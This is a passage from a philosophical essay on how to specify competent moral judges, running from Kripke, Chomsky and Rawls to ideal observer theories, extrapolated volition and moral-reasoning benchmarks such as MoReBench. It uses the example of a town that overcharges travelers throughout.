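Boghossian objects that a judgment must already have content before it can determine anything. If every fact about content depended on someone's judgments about content, no judgment could be the first to have content. This is convincing against judgment-dependence as a theory of all content, but it doesn't count against the narrower claim that facts about what is fashionable, or perhaps about what is unfair, depend on the best judgments about them. Wright's two demands are also a good test of any description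 of a competent judge, whether or not her judgments determine the facts.

### Competence and performance

Linguists have long used an idealization of the kind these philosophers are looking for. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, her actual use of it, which also depends on factors such as memory and attention. Most people struggle to understand the sentence "The cheese the mouse the cat chased ate was stale." With a pencil, they can work out that the cat chased the mouse, the mouse ate the cheese and the cheese was stale. A linguist can therefore count the sentence as grammatical and attribute the difficulty to memory.

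Kripke discussed the distinction between competence and performance in a long footnote. He said he found the usual arguments for it persuasive but denied that it could help a dispositionalist. To call something a limit on performance is to say that it keeps a person from following her rule, so we must already understand what following a rule is. He added that if Wittgenstein's skeptical solution is correct, linguists may have to reconsider what they are doing when they explain speech by rules.

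Chomsky replied in *Knowledge of Language* (1986) that linguists attribute rules to people as part of an ordinary empirical theory, which can be well supported even though the evidence never proves it. Although this doesn't answer Kripke's question about what makes it true that someone is following one rule and not a deviant version of it, it explains how we can have good evidence in everyday cases, where nobody is proposing quaddition. A real limit on performance, for example, should show up in other tasks as well. Psychologists can measure how many digits a woman can keep in mind without asking her to add anything. If her sums start to go wrong at about that length, and improve when she has paper, it is more reasonable to credit her with addition and an ordinary memory than with a function that changes at that point.

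The same kinds of evidence distinguish Oscar from a man who only sometimes forgets to carry. The table shows what we would expect of each.

| Evidence | A man who sometimes forgets to carry | Oscar |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Makes more errors in long sums, and fewer if he writes down the digits he carries | Goes wrong in any sum that needs a carry, with or without paper |
| Self-correction | Changes most of his wrong answers when he checks them | Gets the same answers again, unless he checks by counting |
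| Fatigue | Makes more errors late in the day | Makes as many in the morning as at night |

All three rows suggest that the first man has the right method and sometimes fails to carry it out. For Oscar, the only evidence of a mistake comes from counting, and this is evidence because he himself accepts that "+" and counting ought to give the same result.

### An error that nobody would correct

Suppose everyone in the town, when rested and well informed, judges that overcharging a traveler isn't unfair, and no argument or complaint would ever change their minds. They are in Oscar's position, except that they have no coins to count. Boghossian remarks that magicians presumably depend on shared, predictable mistakes. But a magician's audience, unlike the townspeople, would change its mind if it could see how the trick was done.

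On Warren's account, the townspeople are correct unless their indifference to travelers counts as interference. The account judges interference by the situations in which human cognition evolved, and people have probably favored their own groups for as long as there have been groups. By this standard, partiality looks more like a normal condition for cognition, such as having oxygen, than like an interference, such as alcohol.

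The evidence that linguists use doesn't settle the matter either. A psychologist might show that the townspeople favor insiders in other tasks, just as she might show that a woman has a short memory. But favoring insiders is part of applying some words, such as "unneighborly", while nobody thinks that forgetting digits is part of adding. So she could show that the townspeople have this tendency without showing that it interferes with their use of "unfair".

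On Pettit's account, the townspeople have no disagreement to resolve unless travelers count as fellow users of the word "unfair". If travelers do count, there is a disagreement, because the locals call the overcharging "not unfair" and the travelers call it "unfair". People could reach agreement by discounting the locals, who profit from the overcharging, or by discounting the travelers, who would like to pay less. Long-run agreement might favor whichever group is larger or more stubborn, but neither quality makes anyone a better judge of fairness.

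Jackman's account can draw on more than the townspeople's verdicts, because they surely also hold general beliefs about unfairness. They may say, for instance, that it is unfair to charge one person more than another for the same loaf. If they would drop their verdict about travelers on noticing that it conflicts with this principle, they have been making a mistake that they are disposed to correct. In the present case, however, they would keep the verdict and add "unless he's a stranger" to the principle. If meaning depends on what they would accept after revising their beliefs, they have made no mistake. Jackman doesn't insist on that version of holism. A holist could give the original principle more weight than the townspeople do, but would then have to explain why it should outweigh a verdict they would never give up.

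Wright's demands allow conditions that would expose the error, if it is one. For example, we could require that a judge not know where the victim comes from. This condition is substantial, and we can check whether it holds without knowing which acts are unfair. A judge who met it couldn't favor neighbors and would presumably call the overcharging unfair every time. But hiding the victim's origin from judges, like deleting it from training data, makes sense only if we already think the origin is irrelevant to fairness. So a condition can satisfy both of Wright's demands even though our reason for choosing it presupposes the answer. John Rawls had to make choices of this kind when he tried to describe competent moral judges in 1951.

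One way to avoid the circle is to stop asking whether the town is correct. In *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism*, Guardo (2025) accepts Kripke's conclusion that nothing fixes correctness conditions for words. He proposes to think of meaning as agreement in dispositions, or as stability of dispositions when a speaker is alone, and argues that people could still communicate. On this view, the townspeople agree with one another and disagree with the travelers, and there is no further question about whose use of the word is correct. But a traveler who complains that the town is wrong about unfairness would then be reporting only that he is disposed to speak differently.

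Boghossian ended his 1989 paper more sympathetic to the opposite view, that facts about meaning are real, irreducible and independent of anyone's judgment. If that view is right, the townspeople could mean unfair by "unfair" and still be wrong about travelers forever, even in the best conditions anyone could describe. But they could also mean unfair-to-insiders, and the view offers no way to tell which they mean.

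## Competent moral judges

People can usually choose an arbitrator without a theory of meaning. They look for someone sensible who knows the facts and has nothing to gain. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) tried to turn this practice into a method for finding principles to decide between conflicting interests. He hoped to find them by studying the judgments of people who judge well, much as logicians study good inferences to find the rules of evidence. The article grew out of his doctoral dissertation, in which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, he had turned away from the influential program of analyzing what moral concepts mean.

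### Rawls's judges

A competent judge, for Rawls, has four traits to a sufficient degree:

1. Intelligence. An ordinary amount is enough, because he assumed that moral insight doesn't belong only to the brilliant.
2. Knowledge. She knows what an average person knows about the world, and also the particular facts of the case.
3. Reasonableness. She forms beliefs on evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, and tries to allow for her own prejudices.
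4. Sympathetic knowledge. She understands the interests at stake, from experience or by imagination. She doesn't treat her own preferences as the measure of what they are worth, and she appraises each with the care she would give it if it were hers.

Rawls insisted that the list leave out the judge's verdicts and principles. He wanted to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges seem to apply it intuitively. If a judge counted as competent only when she applied the principle, the argument would be circular, so he tried to choose traits that help people come to know things. He contrasted his method with ideologies that reserve knowledge of justice for one race or class. By this standard, an elder in the town couldn't claim that only locals are competent to judge how locals treat travelers.

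Even a competent judge sometimes judges badly, so Rawls counted only her "considered judgments", which meet seven further conditions. Jiang and colleagues cite his article to support building Delphi from people's particular judgments, but they took those judgments from crowdworkers. The table compares Rawls's conditions with the usual situation of a crowdworker labeling a one-sentence case.

| Rawls's condition | The crowdworker |
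|---|---|
| The judge won't suffer for her verdict | Mostly meets it, though she may worry that an unusual answer will cost her the payment |
| She has nothing to gain from deciding one way | Meets it |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably of a familiar kind | Judges familiar but invented cases |
| She has looked into the facts and everyone concerned has had a hearing | Has one sentence and hears nobody |
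| She feels certain | May or may not, and researchers seldom ask |
| Competent judges elsewhere and at other times agree | Agrees with other workers, at best |
| She isn't consciously and systematically applying ethical principles | May be, and researchers seldom ask |

Most of Delphi's data also come from a collection of everyday social rules, whereas Rawls wanted a judge's verdicts on particular cases. He let the judge rely on common-sense rules, such as that promises ought to be kept. He excluded only verdicts reached by systematically applying ethical principles, because he meant to test such principles against the verdicts.

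Rawls hoped to work out an "explication" from the considered judgments, a set of principles that an intelligent person could apply to the same cases and reach the same verdicts. A verdict predictor does something similar with crowdworkers' judgments, but Rawls wanted a few principles in ordinary language that an average person could grasp. He added that an explication does not describe what the judges mean by their words. So if competent judges everywhere would decide for the overcharged traveler in the town, that is a reason to give him his money back, whatever the locals mean by "unfair".

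### Hidden moral content

Rawls's first trait needs no moral assumptions, since psychologists can test intelligence without deciding what is fair. The second, knowledge of the relevant facts, needs a few. Every case has endlessly many facts, and whoever describes the case to the judge has to decide that the buyer's hometown might matter and the color of his hat doesn't. But she can include more facts than the judge needs, so these assumptions don't do much harm.

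A good detective or doctor would also have most of the traits that make up reasonableness. The exception is the requirement to allow for one's prejudices, because it depends on which leanings count as prejudices. Suppose the shopkeeper's sister knows that she cares less about travelers than about neighbors. She will try to correct for this if she considers it a prejudice, but not if she considers it loyalty that deserves the weight she gives it. Either way, she may have the self-knowledge and make the conscientious effort that Rawls requires.

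Sympathetic knowledge has the most moral content of the traits Rawls required. He could defend the others on the grounds that they help in any kind of inquiry. His only defense of sympathy was that people believe it is necessary for making fair decisions. Presumably they believe this because they have seen unsympathetic people decide unfairly, which they could recognize only if they already had some idea of fairness. The requirement also covers all the interests in conflict, including the traveler's, so someone who thinks outsiders' interests count for less has a reason to reject it.

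The requirement makes a verdict for the traveler more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A judge could imagine the traveler's loss as vividly as if it were her own and still decide for the shopkeeper, just as many people see nothing wrong with a library that charges nonresidents for a card. She can appraise two interests with equal care without concluding that they have equal claims.

If some judges in the town have all four traits and still approve of the overcharging, while equally competent judges elsewhere condemn it, the condition that competent judges agree is not met. Neither group's verdicts are then stable in Rawls's sense and, oddly, this leaves no considered judgment about travelers at all. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil defends the reliance on consensus against R. M. Hare and Peter Singer, who accused Rawls of subjectivism. O'Neil admits that different societies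 could reach conflicting and equally valid sets of judgments, but considers it unlikely.

### Ideal observers

In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed a much more idealized judge than Rawls had. On his theory, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows every nonmoral fact and is "omnipercipient" (roughly, able to picture all of those facts vividly at once), disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because including them would have made the definition circular.

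Roderick Firth thought that any plausible description of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God". In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe quotes this remark and objects that we cannot find out how such a being would react and have no clear reason to care.

Firth's requirement that the observer be "disinterested" raises a further difficulty. He meant that she has no special interest in particular people or things, so she can't favor her brother or her own town. But she could hold that shopkeepers everywhere must honor the marked price only for their neighbors. This principle refers to no particular person, and she can apply it consistently even while imagining every traveler's annoyance. Another observer with all the same characteristics might reject it. Thomas Carson has argued that if ideal observers agree about only some moral issues, the theory leads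 to a position between objectivism and relativism.

Ben-Moshe prefers a more human observer, the impartial spectator of Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. Smith thought we learn to see ourselves through other people's eyes. We then discover that the people around us are sometimes misinformed or have a stake in the matter, so we imagine a spectator who is well informed and has no stake. Ben-Moshe divides this development into two stages. A societal spectator corrects for ignorance and selfishness but keeps the society's own standards. Among slaveholders, such a spectator would weigh the slaveholders' interests fairly and ignore those of the slaves. A universal spectator considers everyone the act affects, and can therefore condemn the society's standards.

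In the town, the societal spectator would object to a shopkeeper who charged his cousin less than his other neighbors, but only the universal spectator would take the travelers into account. According to Ben-Moshe, we get from the societal spectator to the universal one by not arbitrarily limiting who counts as a person concerned. But calling a limit arbitrary is a moral judgment here. Most of us would readily make that judgment about the slaveholders' limit, but the townspeople would dispute it about their own, because they think they have a good reason for it.

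### Ideal conditions and moral grammar

Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, idealizes the circumstances but leaves the judge more or less unchanged. He proposes, roughly, that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then asks who "we" are and which conditions are ideal. He answers the second question by requiring the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. For example, a townsman would have to imagine in detail both a life in which shopkeepers charge everyone the same price and one in which they don't.

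This requirement has less moral content than Rawls's sympathy, because it doesn't tell him to care equally about everyone he imagines. For the same reason, it may leave his preference for neighbors untouched. The answer to the second question then matters a great deal. If "we" are the townspeople, equal prices may not be a value, and if "we" includes the travelers, there may be nothing that all of us would value. (Lewis was defining value in general. Michael Smith (1989), in the same symposium, was concerned with rightness, which is closer to fairness, but he thought a dispositional theory of rightness should derive partly from a theory of value.)

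John Mikhail's account of competence comes from psychology and develops a comparison with grammar that Rawls made in 1971. Most people say that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five, but that he may not push a man in front of it to stop it. They often can't explain the difference. Mikhail infers that they are using unconscious rules, including one that distinguishes harm someone uses as a means from harm that is a side effect. On this view, to be morally competent is to have such a system of rules, and considered judgments are those in which the system operates without interference.

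A psychologist could study this kind of competence without taking sides on any moral question, just as linguists don't tell French speakers they are wrong to put most adjectives after the noun. But if a preference for insiders is among the rules the townspeople have acquired, then they are competent by this standard, and the travelers merely follow different moral rules. Mikhail could reply that he is describing a capacity, and that whether its verdicts are true is a separate question. This is reasonable, but we need to answer that question to choose judges.

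### A dilemma for specifications

These proposals suggest a general dilemma. A morally neutral description of a competent judge may fit people who share an error or people who disagree with one another. But if we add enough moral content to exclude the people we think are mistaken, we have already answered the question we wanted the judges to answer.

Rawls's own principles show how easily the second thing happens. One of them ranks claims to a good by the needs, wants or likings it can satisfy. When people claim shares of food, their need for food is relevant, but the number of letters in their last names isn't, and a traveler's hometown would be equally irrelevant. Rawls offered these principles as an explication of competent judges' verdicts, but he hadn't assembled any judges. He supported the principles with a discussion of the Inquisition and freedom of thought, about which his readers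 already agreed. In *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, Alican (2017) complains that the outcome was more doctrinaire than the method should have allowed, which seems fair on this point.

One reply is that the description of the judges doesn't have to be final. Rawls allowed principles to overturn judgments as well as the reverse. For example, people sometimes blame a man for a character trait that he couldn't have avoided even if he had wanted to. When someone points out that this conflicts with a rule they accept, they often withdraw the blame. Rawls hoped we could also find what caused the original judgment, such as a false belief or a narrow bias. He later called the state in which judgments and principles no longer conflict "reflective equilibrium".

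Researchers could treat the definition of competence in the same way. They might start with Rawls's first three traits and find that the judges accept a general principle against charging people differently for the same thing. If they then noticed that most of the judges who make an exception for travelers have relatives who own shops, they could exclude judges with such relatives from the next round. The second panel would be better than the first by standards that the first panel accepted, and no step in the process assumes that the exception is wrong. But the process works only if the exception has a disreputable cause. If people whose relatives don't own shops make the same exception, and would still make it after hearing every objection, they too have reached an equilibrium.

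The other reply accepts that the requirements for competence have moral content, but denies that this makes the judges useless. One can make a thermometer by marking the liquid's level in freezing water and in boiling water, then dividing the distance between the marks. This assumes two temperatures, but the thermometer can then measure many others. Similarly, nearly everyone agrees that a judge who takes bribes or refuses to hear one side is a bad judge of fairness. These claims are partly moral, but they don't settle whether a hotel may double its prices during a storm. A panel that meets these requirements can therefore still tell us something about whether the price increase is fair.

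By the same reasoning, we could require that the judges give travelers' interests full weight. They would then provide no independent evidence about whether those interests deserve full weight. But we could still learn from them whether a discount for residents is unfair, or whether a shopkeeper may charge more to a customer who enjoys haggling. A townsman who disagrees with the requirement would at least know exactly what to object to, which he wouldn't if the researchers had simply described their judges as reasonable.

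### Extrapolated values

Writers on AI alignment have proposed idealizations in which no existing person serves as the judge. Some start from doubts about giving AI systems people's actual preferences. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, mention the obvious problem that some people are sociopaths and sadists. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful AI should instead follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, had developed further in one another's company and were "more the people we wished we were". The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes converge.

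The first two changes sound morally neutral, but the last depends on each person's own ideals. A townsman who wishes he were kinder to strangers would become kinder to them, while one who is ashamed that he once undercharged a traveler, and wishes he had stood by his neighbors, would become harsher. If neither kind predominates, the extrapolation doesn't converge and the AI has no instruction about travelers.

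Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that any view of this kind faces the problem of choosing which idealization to use. He was discussing the theory, with which he had some sympathy, that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of her would value. In one of his examples, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical mistakes. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She now thinks of this as brainwashing, but after reading the book she would say it had enlightened her. If her idealized self has read everything, it has read this book too. On the theory, there is no independent truth about value that could settle whether the book taught her something or damaged her.

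Carlsmith considered three ways to select the right procedure:

- Independently of anyone's attitudes, for example by giving the person full information. But the result may depend on the order in which she learns things, and facts alone may not tell her how to resolve a conflict between two things she cares about. A being that really knew everything would also be so unlike her that she might not trust it.
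- By her actual attitudes, so that she is idealized in the way she now favors. But she may be torn about this as well, and she could no longer be mistaken about it.
- By her idealized attitudes. This is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. It also isn't enough that the idealized self endorses the procedure that produced it, because a successfully brainwashed person would do that too.

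He still thought idealization had some value. Very few plausible idealized versions of a person would devote their lives to eating bricks, so someone who did that would be making a mistake by the standards of nearly all her idealized versions. Where those versions disagree, he thought that she has to decide which of them to listen to, and that no fact about them settles the choice.

The objection is strongest against theories on which the idealized judge's verdict makes something valuable or unfair. If unfairness doesn't depend on what anyone would judge, the verdict is only evidence, and imperfect evidence is still useful. But suppose one idealized townsman spends a year on the road before he studies his town's history, and another does the two in the opposite order. If they end up disagreeing about travelers, we still need some further reason to believe one of them.

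### Selecting, weighting and deliberating

Researchers who collect moral judgments can't idealize anyone to this extent, but they do choose whom to believe. They usually count agreement as competence, as in ETHICS and in Dawid and Skene's method. This avoids having to define a competent judge, but it doesn't remove errors that most judges share.

In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed a different approach called jury learning. Their model predicts how each annotator would label a case, and the model's user chooses what kinds of people sit on a simulated jury. Someone building a hate speech filter might give more seats to members of the groups that such speech targets. One reason to trust these jurors is that they know something about the harm, and another is that they have a right to a say. A victim may know well how an insult feels but not be the best judge of what the person who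 said it deserves.

Annotators can also discuss a case before they label it. This comes closer to meeting Rawls's condition that everyone concerned should have a hearing, and it can correct mistakes caused by overlooking a fact or an argument. But if all the annotators come from the town, they may not think of the traveler's side. A confident speaker can also persuade the others to adopt a worse view, and the labels will then agree more closely than they would have without the discussion.

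Reasonable people often disagree, so in many cases Snoswell and colleagues recommend asking whether a verdict is reasonable instead of looking for one correct verdict. Only 10 of the 69 papers they surveyed did this. This standard is more modest, but someone still has to decide which verdicts meet it.

### Philosophers with scoring guides

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, asked experts which considerations a good answer should contain, leaving the verdict open. The 53 experts had either a doctorate related to moral philosophy or experience the researchers judged equivalent. About 64 percent had doctorates, and 83 percent came from the United States, Britain or Canada. They wrote scoring guides for 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show she cares. A second expert reviewed each guide. The guides contain 23,018 criteria, each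 weighted from −3 (very harmful) to +3 (essential).

An answer gains credit for each positive criterion it meets and each negative one it avoids. If a guide had criteria weighted +3, +2, +1 and −3, an answer that failed only the +2 criterion would get 7 out of 9 points, or 78 percent. A language model grades the answers because human experts would take too long to check so many criteria.

The guides don't seem to favor one side of a dilemma. For 30 cases, the researchers had some experts write good arguments for one conclusion and others for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Competence here means raising the right considerations and connecting them properly, so two competent judges can reach opposite verdicts.

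The written reasoning of fourteen models from 2025 satisfied, on average, 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48 percent of those about weighing considerations against one another. The largest model did not get the best score in any of the five model families with several sizes. Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models have to write out more of their reasoning, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. This is plausible, but it implies that the score partly measures how much a model writes down.

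Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the results are too pessimistic. The experts had to list everything that might matter, while the models had to answer a question, and a good answer doesn't normally mention it all. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write scoring guides too. On 100 cases, guides from three leading models contained between 83.6 and 89.0 percent of the content of the experts' guides, by weight. The same models' ordinary answers had scored about 70 percent.

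They also argue that many of the experts' criteria are too specific. The benchmark's instructions say that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, not one particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposed changes. The two models rewrote 44 percent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

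It is right to compare like with like. In Chiu and colleagues' own test, even the essays that experts wrote as examples of good reasoning scored far below the maximum of 1, so a model that misses many criteria may be doing no worse than a philosopher would. But other figures suggest that the revised measures are too easy. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, wrote guides that covered 86.2 percent of the experts' content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. After the rewriting, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either very small models reason about ethics almost as well as the best models of early 2026, or the test no longer distinguishes between them.

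Making a criterion more general makes it easier to satisfy. In the traveler's case, an expert might require an answer to mention that he can't compare prices before he buys, while a rewritten version might require only that it take his situation into account. The expert's criterion is tied more closely to one line of argument, but it is also closer to what a perceptive judge would notice. In the original benchmark, people counted as competent because of their training. In the revision, language models judged whether those people had followed the instructions and also graded the answers. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a scoring guide can't show whether an argument is valid as a whole, and recommend that humans supervise guides written by models.

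### Choosing judges for the town

A researcher could use any of these methods to get labels for overcharged travelers. The results below are guesses, but they show how much the choice of method matters.

| Method | Who counts as competent, and why | Likely result for travelers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of local workers | People who agree with most others | "Not unfair" |
| Simulated jury | People the researcher seats, because the practice affects them | Depends on how many seats the travelers get |
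| Discussion before labeling | Anyone who has heard both sides | "Unfair" if the locals had never considered the traveler's side, and otherwise no change |
| Rawls's judges | People with the four traits, wherever they live | "Unfair" if they agree, and no considered judgment if they don't |
| Experts' scoring guide | Philosophers, because of their training | No verdict, but a low score for answers that ignore the traveler |

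The researcher could also use several methods and compare them. Perhaps the travelers, the philosophers and judges from other towns all say "unfair", and so do locals who don't know where the customer came from. Only locals who know he is a stranger say "not unfair". Because the first four groups have different biases, their agreement is better evidence than a larger number of votes from any one of them.

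It is evidence that overcharging travelers is unfair in the outsiders' sense of the word, but it doesn't show that the locals mean the same thing. If the locals' word worked like "unneighborly", those who didn't know the customer's origin might take him for a neighbor and apply it, while those who knew he was a traveler would correctly withhold it. Asking each group whether a shopkeeper may charge a stranger more would avoid this problem.
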